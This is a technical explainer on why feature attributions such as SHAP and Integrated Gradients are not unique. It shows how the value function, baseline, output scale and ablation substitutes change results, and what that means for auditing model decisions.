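# Non-uniqueness of Feature Attributions and Its Consequences for Auditing Model Decisions

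## What a feature attribution is and which choices it leaves open

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides a machine-learning model's output for one input among the features. When a lender's model refuses a loan application, for example, an attribution might assign most of the refusal to the applicant's debts, less to income and very little to the length of the credit history. According to Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, applicants need attributions to contest a refusal, analysts use them to look for decisions based on age, gender or race, and companies rely on them to meet legal duties to explain automated decisions.

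The best-known methods are LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and Integrated Gradients (2017). SHAP and Integrated Gradients come with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have, and with proofs that only one method satisfies them all. However, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) points out that several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still contradict each other in practice. A numerical example of one decision shows how this can happen.

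### Dividing one loan refusal

Suppose a lender's model $f$ uses three features, income, debt and length of credit history, to estimate the chance, in percent, that an applicant will repay. The lender refuses everyone whose estimate is below 45. One applicant, $x$, has a low income, high debt and a short history. The model's estimate $f(x)$ is 38, so the lender refuses. If the lender knew nothing about an applicant, it would start from an estimate of 60. The attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_{\text{income}}, \phi_{\text{debt}}, \phi_{\text{history}})$ that divides the difference, $38 - 60 = -22$ points, among the three features.

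Dividing it requires knowing what the output would be if only some of the features were known. The rule that supplies those outputs is the value function, $v$. For each set $S$ of known features, $v(S)$ is the change from the starting estimate, so $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Let the figures for this applicant be:

| Known features | Estimate | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60 | 0 |
| income | 56 | −4 |
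| debt | 50 | −10 |
| history | 58 | −2 |
| income, debt | 40 | −20 |
| income, history | 54 | −6 |
| debt, history | 48 | −12 |
| all three | 38 | −22 |

Credit history is easy to attribute because it lowers the score by 2 points regardless of which other features are known. Income and debt are harder because together they lower it by 20 points, 6 more than the 14 they account for separately. Someone has to choose how to assign those 6 points between the two features.

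The usual rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a cooperative game should share what they earn together, and proposed what is now the Shapley value. With $d$ features in the set $N$, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ joins the features in $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the features arrive one at a time in random order. So the Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival.

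Three features can be added in six orders. Income subtracts 4 points in the three orders where it comes before debt and 10 points in the three where it comes after, for an average of −7. Debt subtracts 10 points in three orders and 16 in the other three, for an average of −13. History subtracts 2 points in every order. The attribution is therefore (−7, −13, −2).

### The axioms and what Shapley proved

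Why average over orders, and not do something else? The case for it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$. Here −7, −13 and −2 make −22.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute the same get the same. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
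- Linearity: $\phi_i(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\phi_i(v) + \beta\phi_i(w)$ for any two value functions $v$ and $w$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If a lender averages two models, the attributions average too.

Shapley originally used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. His version of efficiency included the dummy axiom, because it required any group containing every player who affects the payoff to share the entire payoff. Shapley proved that the formula above is the only one that satisfies the axioms.

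Sarpong and Commey sketch a short proof using "unanimity games", value functions that equal 1 when every feature in some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, the dummy axiom gives features outside $T$ zero, and symmetry and completeness split the 1 equally among the features in $T$. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity determines its attributions too. The loan's value function breaks down into −4 for income alone, −10 for debt alone, −2 for history alone and −6 for income and debt as a pair. Splitting the −6 equally between income and debt gives −7 for income, −13 for debt and −2 for history, the same attributions as before.

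The 1953 theorem did not cover a case like this one. Shapley proved it for superadditive games, in which two separate groups always earn at least as much together as apart, as Dubey recounts in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975). Income and debt break that condition, since −20 is less than −14. Dubey extended the result to all games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) addresses a different concern, that the axioms might get their force from comparisons with games nobody cares about. It shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to the game in question, its subgames (the same game with fewer players) and the sums and differences of these.

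The theorem takes $v$ as given and fixes one way to divide it. This is natural in game theory, where the payoff of each group is part of the problem, but a lender's model doesn't come with a table of these payoffs. The model needs all three inputs to produce any output, so to get the estimate of 50 for "debt alone", someone had to decide what to feed it in place of income and history. They might have used the values of one typical applicant (a baseline) or averaged over many past applicants (a reference distribution), either all of them or only those with similar debts. Each rule fills the table with different numbers, each table has its own Shapley value, and the theorem applies equally to all of them.

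### How "unique" came into machine learning

Others had already used Shapley values to explain predictions, but the uniqueness argument reached a wide audience with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee grouped six existing methods, including LIME, into a class of "additive" methods, whose attributions sum to the model's output. They stated that within this class, only Shapley values have three properties: local accuracy, missingness, and consistency. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that features absent from the input get zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall.

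Their statement holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule for turning a list of present and absent features into something the model can process. In the terms used above, that rule fixes the value function. In the next section of the paper, Lundberg and Lee chose a value function equal to the model's expected output given the known features, with the optional simplification of treating the features as independent. They did not derive this choice from the theorem. A year later, a section heading in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) omitted the condition and presented SHAP values "as the only consistent and locally accurate individualized feature attributions".

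The theorem itself also contained an error. Lundberg and Lee had argued that consistency makes the symmetry axiom redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), gives a counterexample that puts the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution in that order. This method satisfies all three properties, but when two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, it gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second only because of their order. Van Batenburg proved the theorem after restoring symmetry and restricting the conditions to features that are present. The error matters less in practice than the missing condition does, since SHAP software computes the symmetric version anyway, but it shows that the field had relied on the theorem without checking it carefully.

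In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defined attributions as explanations of an input relative to a baseline. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. They proved that it is the only single-path method of its kind that treats symmetric features alike. They also noted that if averaging over several paths is allowed, the Shapley value satisfies the axioms too and gives different numbers.

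Sundararajan and colleagues had tried to evaluate attributions by experiment, but reported that no test they could think of could separate the effects of a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, and artifacts of altering the data. Axioms seemed to avoid this problem, which made a uniqueness theorem appealing. Three years later, in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) surveyed the ways researchers had applied the Shapley value and found that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They explain that the axioms hold for the value function $v$, while users assume they hold for the model $f$. Under some value functions, a feature that the model never uses can receive a large attribution without violating any axiom about $v$.

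"Meaningless" is slightly too strong, because the theorem does prevent anyone from dividing $v$ however they like once $v$ is fixed. But it does not restrict the choice of $v$.

### The choices that remain

Sarpong and Commey organize the field around five such choices. Two matter mainly for methods outside the Shapley family. LIME randomly alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results, so someone has to decide which alterations count as nearby. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass a score backwards through the layers of a neural network and need a rule for what is conserved as it passes.

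Their scheme treats the model's output and its list of features as fixed. In practice somebody chooses those too, which adds two rows to the table. Gevaert and Saeys also reduce many of the same methods to three choices, but they include the behavior to be explained, along with how to remove features and how to summarize the results.

| Choice | What it settles | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what the output is when some features are unknown | SHAP and other Shapley methods |
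| Baseline or reference distribution | what the decision is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, most Shapley methods |
| Path | the route from baseline to input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME |
| Conservation rule | what passes back through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |
| Output scale | probability, log odds or final decision | all methods |
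| Grouping of features | what counts as one feature | all methods |

Separate sections cover the value function and the baseline. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows the effect of the path. Suppose a model takes two numbers and outputs the smaller one. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line between these points, where the first number is always the smaller one, so it gives that number all the credit. The Shapley value is computed by changing one number at a time. The output rises only once both have changed, so each number gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective".

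The choice of output scale can change an attribution. Converting the loan estimates from probabilities to log odds (the logarithm of the chance of repayment over the chance of default) barely changes the shares, because the relation between the two scales is almost linear between 38 and 60 percent. Near 0 or 100 percent the relation is far from linear, and the choice can matter a good deal. Explaining the decision itself changes the loan attribution much more. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the estimate falls below the cutoff of 45 and 0 otherwise. Only the two rows that contain both income and debt now count as refusals, so income and debt get a half each and credit history gets zero. On the probability scale, debt weighed nearly twice as much as income, and credit history had a nonzero share. Yes-or-no outputs also weaken the theorem. Dubey showed that Shapley's axioms no longer determine a single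 division if one considers only games with values 0 and 1 in which adding a player never lowers the value. One of the axioms has to be changed to restore uniqueness.

The way features are grouped also changes the attribution, though less visibly. Suppose the lender had recorded debt as two features, card debt and a car loan, and the estimate fell below the cutoff only when both were combined with the low income. Each of the three features would then get a third of the refusal, and debt's total share would rise from a half to two thirds, although no decision had changed. For images, some grouping is routine. LIME, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, attributes a prediction to patches of neighboring pixels.

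Coarsening a feature's values can also change its attribution. For one person in US census data, Hwang and colleagues found that age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. After they sorted ages into 12 ranges, its weight fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth, although the model was unchanged. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how much of this kind of change is noise from the random sampling that the usual software uses to estimate SHAP values. Patel trained a model to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, froze it, and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of wider bins. Across six binning schemes, the predicted class changed for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of 120 people. For 45 to 94 percent, the class stayed the same but the attribution to age changed by more than it does in 95 percent of reruns with no change to the data.

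In Patel's data, however, the ranking of the features hardly changed, so the fall from first place to fifth is better read as a possible outcome than as the usual one. Patel also proved that, for the sampling version of SHAP, binning is equivalent to giving the unchanged model a binned applicant and a binned reference population. Part of the change is therefore in the input rather than the explanation.

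### What an auditor wants to know

An audit of a model decision checks whether the decision met some standard, such as a law, a supervisor's rule or the lender's own policy. The provider runs the model and usually supplies the explanation. The auditor checks the model, the explanation or both on behalf of others, such as applicants, a regulator or a court. Auditors use attributions to answer different, fairly specific questions.

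*Does the model use this feature?* Hwang and colleagues describe the usual reading, in which a high Shapley value for age or race suggests that the feature strongly influenced the outcome and may raise legal concerns. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the reverse case, in which an analyst has to confirm that a feature plays no role. Both questions are about whether the output of $f$ ever changes when only this feature changes. An attribution can mislead here, as in the loan example, where credit history gets zero on the decision scale even though the model uses it for every applicant.

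*Does the model use a proxy?* A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature, as a postcode may about ethnicity. If the lender never gives the model ethnicity as an input, an attribution over the model's inputs normally has no entry for it. Whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity depends on how the two are associated in the population, which cannot be determined from the model alone.

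A refused applicant most wants to know what would change the outcome. If the estimates in the table were made by filling in a typical applicant's values for whatever was unknown, then a typical debt would raise this applicant from 38 to 54, and a typical income would raise them to 48. Either change would be enough for approval. These gains of 16 and 10 points differ from the attribution's 13 for debt and 7 for income because the Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown too.

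To answer "Why this person and not that one?", we compare the applicant with a particular applicant whom the lender approved. If the two had the same income and credit history and differed only in debt, debt accounts for the entire gap between their estimates. Income accounts for none of it, although it accounted for 7 of the 22 points in the comparison with the typical applicant.

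## Baselines: how the comparison input changes the answer

The approved applicant in the last comparison served as a baseline. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both start from a baseline, and changing it can move all the credit from one feature to another.

### One function, three baselines

Let $x$ be the input to explain, $x'$ the baseline and $f$ the model. Baseline Shapley, as Sundararajan and Najmi define it, is the Shapley value of

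$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

the output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take their baseline values. When no single baseline stands out, they draw baselines from a reference distribution $D$ and use the average output:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})\bigr].$$

Because the Shapley value is linear, this gives the same result as computing Baseline Shapley once per baseline and averaging the attributions. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line from baseline to input:

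$$\phi_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 g_i(x' + t\Delta)\,dt.$$

The change from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ is $\Delta = x - x'$, and the gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which the output changes with feature $i$ alone. Integrated Gradients averages $g_i$ along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by $\Delta_i$, the change in feature $i$.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ in a counterexample that is small enough to work by hand. The function's output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so with any of those three points as the baseline, the attribution method has a total of 1 to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

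Consider the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), raising one feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the feature raised second gets credit for the whole increase. Each feature is second in one of the two possible orders, so Baseline Shapley gives each 1/2. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal $t$. The gradient is $x_2^2 = t^2$ for the first feature, which integrates to 1/3, and $2x_1x_2 = 2t^2$ for the second, which integrates to 2/3. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so both methods give all the credit to the second. With the baseline (0, 1), both give all the credit to the first.

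| Baseline | Baseline Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) | Both features rose from 0 to 1. How should they share the gain? |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | The first feature was already 1. What did raising the second add? |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | The second feature was already 1. What did raising the first add? |

The model, the input and the amount to divide are the same in every row, so an auditor cannot use them to decide which row to use.

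In the first row, the two methods also define "share" differently. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from 0 to 1 in one jump, while Integrated Gradients raises both gradually and together. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by cutting each feature's change into $m$ small steps and applying the Shapley value to the steps. For this function, the first feature's share is $(2m+1)/(6m)$, which is 1/2 with one step, 5/12 with two and 0.35 with ten, and approaches 1/3 as the steps shrink.

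Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prefer Integrated Gradients, which changes the features gradually, to the Shapley value. For products of powers with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, they consider an equal split naive and a 100-to-1 split equitable.

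Preferring Integrated Gradients to Baseline Shapley is reasonable if the values between the baseline and the input are meaningful. But if the features are yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, squaring changes nothing, so the models $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ give every real applicant the same output. For an applicant with two yeses and a baseline of two noes, Integrated Gradients still gives (1/3, 2/3) for the first model and (1/2, 1/2) for the second, because it uses gradients at values between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have. Baseline Shapley avoids this by using only the baseline and input values, but it can combine them into unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that for images it mixes pixels from the picture with black pixels, while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline only dims the picture.

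### What the uniqueness theorems settle

When each feature is either present or absent, only one attribution method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms once features can take a range of values. They add affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, say from dollars to thousands of dollars, does not change the attributions. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all five axioms, so separating them requires one more.

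For Baseline Shapley, the extra axiom is demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising the feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients can break this rule, as it does for the earlier model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the full output of 1 to the first number. If that number rises to 4, the output rises to 3, but the second number is now the smaller one and receives the full attribution. The first number's attribution therefore falls from 1 to 0, whereas under Baseline Shapley it rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

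The extra axiom for Integrated Gradients is proportionality. When a model's output depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the axiom requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Proportionality makes sense for two debts in the same currency, but it rarely applies to income and age, because few models simply add them.

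Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier argued that Integrated Gradients is unique, citing a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. They concluded from it that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (models with identical outputs get identical attributions). They also argued that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric features alike.

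But Friedman's theorem also allows mixtures of paths, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum state it in that form in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). The Shapley value is one such mixture because it averages over all the routes that change one feature at a time. So symmetry could at most single out the straight line among individual paths, and Lerma and Lucas showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) that it doesn't quite do that either. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all the others.

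Lundstrom and colleagues found a further gap. Friedman assumed that costs never fall as demand grows and that cost shares are never negative, but a neural network's output can fall as an input grows. Their counterexample uses $f = x_1x_2$, baseline (0, 0), input (1, 0) and a path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Adding up gradients along this path gives attributions of (1, −1). The method satisfies all four axioms, yet it attributes −1 to a feature that is 0 in both the baseline and the input, which no mixture of direct paths could do.

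To rule out such detours, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline toward the input never lowers the output. The proofs by Sundararajan and Najmi had borrowed from cost sharing in the same way, and the new axiom also repairs them. The counterexample to those proofs shows a gap in the argument, but no one would use it as an attribution method, because it attributes $f(x') - f(x)$ to a single feature, which has the wrong sign and fails completeness.

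Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later strengthened the case that Integrated Gradients is unique. If a method uses a single path that never doubles back, symmetry and affine scale invariance together require that path to be a straight line, because scale invariance requires the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. They also proved that Integrated Gradients is the only attribution method of any kind that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, proportionality and non-decreasing positivity.

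Two further results replace proportionality with other conditions. The first requires that if one model is at least as sensitive to a feature as a second model is to another feature at every point, the first feature gets at least as much attribution per unit of change. The second starts from the division by exponents and extends it to smooth models through their polynomial approximations. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn still think a single best method is unlikely, and they treat these special axioms as indications of where Integrated Gradients is suitable.

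None of the axioms restricts the baseline $x'$. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ for whichever $x'$ the user supplies, and the other axioms also hold for every pair of input and baseline. The attributions in all three rows of the table therefore satisfy the axioms.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a baseline an advantage. To explain a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. Age then gets an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. An applicant may find that helpful, but an auditor who is looking for age discrimination and doesn't know the baseline would wrongly conclude that age did not affect the decision.

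### When a feature matches its baseline

Age gets zero because its value equals the baseline value. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero here, and in Baseline Shapley replacing a value with itself changes nothing. The same happens with images. Many users take an all-black image as the baseline, so every black pixel in the picture gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes a blackbird, where the black pixels may be the ones that matter.

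The usual remedy is to average over several baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that averages the results for a black and a white image. A black pixel can now receive credit because it differs from the white image. They also mention work by Erion and others that averages over training images.

But averaging attributions over several baselines can simply give zero attribution to different pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel's brightness $b$, between 0 and 1, by a weight $w$ and adds up the results. A pixel's attribution is $wb$ against a black baseline and $w(b-1)$ against a white one, which averages to $w(b - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Black pixels now get $-\tfrac{w}{2}$, while mid-gray pixels get zero. If the baselines are training images, a pixel gets zero when its brightness equals its average over those images.

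Whether that is a fault depends on the question being asked. Janzing and colleagues consider it natural that a feature at its average value contributes nothing to an output's deviation from the average. But this does not mean that the model ignores the feature.

Averaging over baselines reduces the dependence on one arbitrary input, but someone still has to choose the population, and the average may not match any individual comparison. For $x_1x_2^2$, averaging over the baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each feature 1/2, although each comparison attributes the whole difference to one feature. When features are correlated, the sampling method also matters. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f = x_1x_2$ in a population where half the members are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the difference to explain is 1/2 if each baseline is a whole member of the population, and 3/4 if each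 feature's baseline value comes from a separately chosen member.

### The scale of the output

Averaging also makes the choice of output scale matter more. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied credit-style models that sum features into a score, convert the score into a probability and approve anyone above a cutoff. The score is the log odds in a logistic model. For a probit model, which converts the score using the normal curve, they derived exact Shapley values for two independent, normally distributed features with mean zero.

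Suppose the average applicant scores 1, the cutoff is 0, and the two features have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An applicant has the values −0.1 and 0.2. Kumar and Chandran's formulas then give these attributions:

| Output | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Probability | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Decision | +0.21 | +0.12 |

The first feature counts slightly against the applicant and matters less than the second when we attribute the score, but it counts in the applicant's favor and matters most when we attribute the probability or the decision.

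Kumar and Chandran explain the reversal by uncertainty. If the lender knows nothing about an applicant, the score could fall anywhere in a wide range, which pulls the expected probability toward one half. Learning that a feature is close to average narrows the range, and because the average applicant is above the cutoff, the expected probability rises. The first feature varies more, so learning it removes more uncertainty, and most of its +0.12 comes from its value being close to average.

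The starting points also differ. The average predicted probability is 66 percent and the approval rate is 67 percent, but an applicant with average features has a predicted probability of 84 percent.

With a single baseline, the signs in this model could not reverse, because replacing a baseline value with the actual one moves the score in one direction and the probability always moves the same way. The signs can reverse only with a population of baselines, some above the applicant's value and some below. A lender that explains its log odds by comparison with an average over past applicants could therefore tell someone that a feature hurt them even though it helped them on the probability scale.

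### Proposals for choosing a baseline

Researchers have kept looking for a better default baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) groups earlier attempts into those that average over baselines, those that construct sets of them, and those that weight the candidates. Each approach needs a rule for which inputs qualify as baselines, and the argument for a particular rule usually depends on domain knowledge.

A baseline of zero means different things in different physical models. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains that zero means no heat in a model of heat flow, but in a model of fluid moving through rock, zero permeability blocks the fluid. "Removing" a patch of rock by setting its permeability to zero therefore adds a barrier. *OperatorSHAP* recommends using the mean as the baseline where zero is not a possible value, and reporting the baseline with every attribution.

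Even among possible values, there may be no natural baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose states circle around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, Integrated Gradients treats the two lobes about equally. With a baseline in the left lobe, importance is close to zero for nearby states and grows toward the right lobe. Both baselines are reasonable, and the second suits someone who wants to know what distinguishes a forecast from those typical of the left lobe.

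For tables of personal data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that a neutral reference point rarely exists, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the logic of the attribution. For example, zero income is a real and unusual circumstance, and an applicant with the average value of every feature may not resemble any real person.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes deriving the baseline for medical data from the input itself. It defines a "perfect counterfactual baseline" as one that produces a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in a minimal set of causal features, and proves that Integrated Gradients attributes perfectly with such a baseline. This result follows almost directly from the black-pixel effect, since every feature outside the chosen set matches its baseline and gets zero attribution.

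The definition also allows more than one baseline. For $x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 1), with 0 as the neutral output, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) qualify, but the first gives all the credit to $x_2$ and the second gives it all to $x_1$. Similarly, if a diagnosis depends on two findings together, a doctor would still have to choose which finding to treat as absent.

Shapley software removes a word by replacing it with others. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) looks for replacements that give the model no information about the answer. The test case is a sentiment model that classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu found that seemingly neutral replacements can shift the prediction. The model's probability of a negative review was 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". With "practice" as the baseline, "plot" therefore seems to make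 the review much more positive.

Lu's remedy is to give more weight to substitutes that leave the model uncertain. This is a sound way to find what made the model less uncertain, but Lu acknowledges that a word can be uninformative on its own and still matter in combination with others. The evidence that the resulting rankings are "faithful" is also weaker than the word implies. Lu used a quantitative test to choose the faithful ranking from candidates that language researchers had proposed, so a ranking counts as faithful if it does well on that test.

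Benchmark scores cannot determine which baseline to use either. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored explanations of 500 photographs by how the prediction changes when pixels are removed or restored. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's proposed method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345, although another method did better with the average-color baseline. A test that removes pixels must replace them with something, so it has its own baseline and may favor explanations that use a similar one.

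Some reports of robustness to the baseline show only that an approximation works whichever baseline the user chooses. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) estimates Shapley values for models of molecules and describes them as robust to the choice of baseline, with a similarity to the exact values of at least 0.976 out of 1 in every case. But it compared each estimate with exact values computed from the same baseline, so the result does not show whether two baselines would produce similar attributions.

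### Removing words and components from language models

The choice of baseline is harder to avoid with language models, because anyone who removes a word or an internal part of the network has to put something in its place. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that common substitutes often produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. These substitutes include black pixels, special mask tokens and embeddings of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). The model's output may then be erratic or overconfident, and the attribution reflects that.

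Recent papers disagree about using mask tokens as baselines. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and states that this cancels the word's meaning without creating an unnatural input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) limits that argument to models that learned what the token means. It uses a language model trained to fill in masked words at any position, so the mask represents missing information. Models that write one word at a time, as most chatbots do, normally have no such training, and the paper argues that zero embeddings and padding tokens are just unfamiliar inputs to them.

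This second position is better supported, since a token can represent missing input only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Even then, Integrated Gradients uses gradients along the whole line between the mask's embedding and the word's, while training that swaps whole words covers only the endpoints.

Researchers who study the internal parts of these models also have to choose a baseline. In a procedure called ablation, they remove a part, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between words), and measure how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation copies its output from a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

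The three ablations test different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation from input to input. Zero ablation removes both, so it tests whether the model needs the head at all. Mean ablation keeps the average, so it tests only whether the model needs what the head adds for a particular input. Resampling goes further by supplying information from another input.

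Zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same operation when a unit's average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1 percent of units most involved in various points of grammar and compared the damage from the two methods. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations were tiny, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.988. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

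Other tests have also found good agreement between substitutes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for school mathematics. The model's score fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3 when they were replaced with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that mean and zero ablation led to the same classification of what two groups of components do, although the sizes of the effects differed. So the substitute often matters little when the question is whether a few important parts are necessary.

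The choice of substitute matters far more in the reverse test, where researchers keep a few parts and replace everything else to see whether those parts are sufficient. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran both tests. When it removed the parts it had identified, the results for the three substitutes were within seven points of each other. When it kept only those parts, the model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampling. The higher figure is misleading because zeros did better by also removing the parts that had been working against the prediction. An auditor who saw only the result for zeros would think the explanation eleven times as successful as the result for resampling suggests.

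The choice of what to replace can matter as much as the choice of substitute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of testing circuits, the small sets of parts and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. Keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected parts, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

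Backup parts, which take over when another part fails, are also hard to find by removing one part at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the known backup heads in GPT-2 small this way. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 when the removed head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with averages. A ranking designed to find backups scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whichever substitute it used. Some of the dependence on the substitute therefore came from using single removals, which are poorly suited to finding backups.

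The choice of baseline also affects which attribution method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods for finding the important parts of a language model, first with values copied from other inputs as the baseline and then with zeros. Several gradient-based methods that did well in the first test did much worse in the second.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the substitutes on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs in a single fact, and record a neuron's value for each. The neuron's own value counts as a dose of +1, the midpoint between the two values as 0, and the value from the other statement as −1. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −2, which pushes it past its value for the false statement, even though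 zeroing sounds like a neutral removal. If the two values were 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint.

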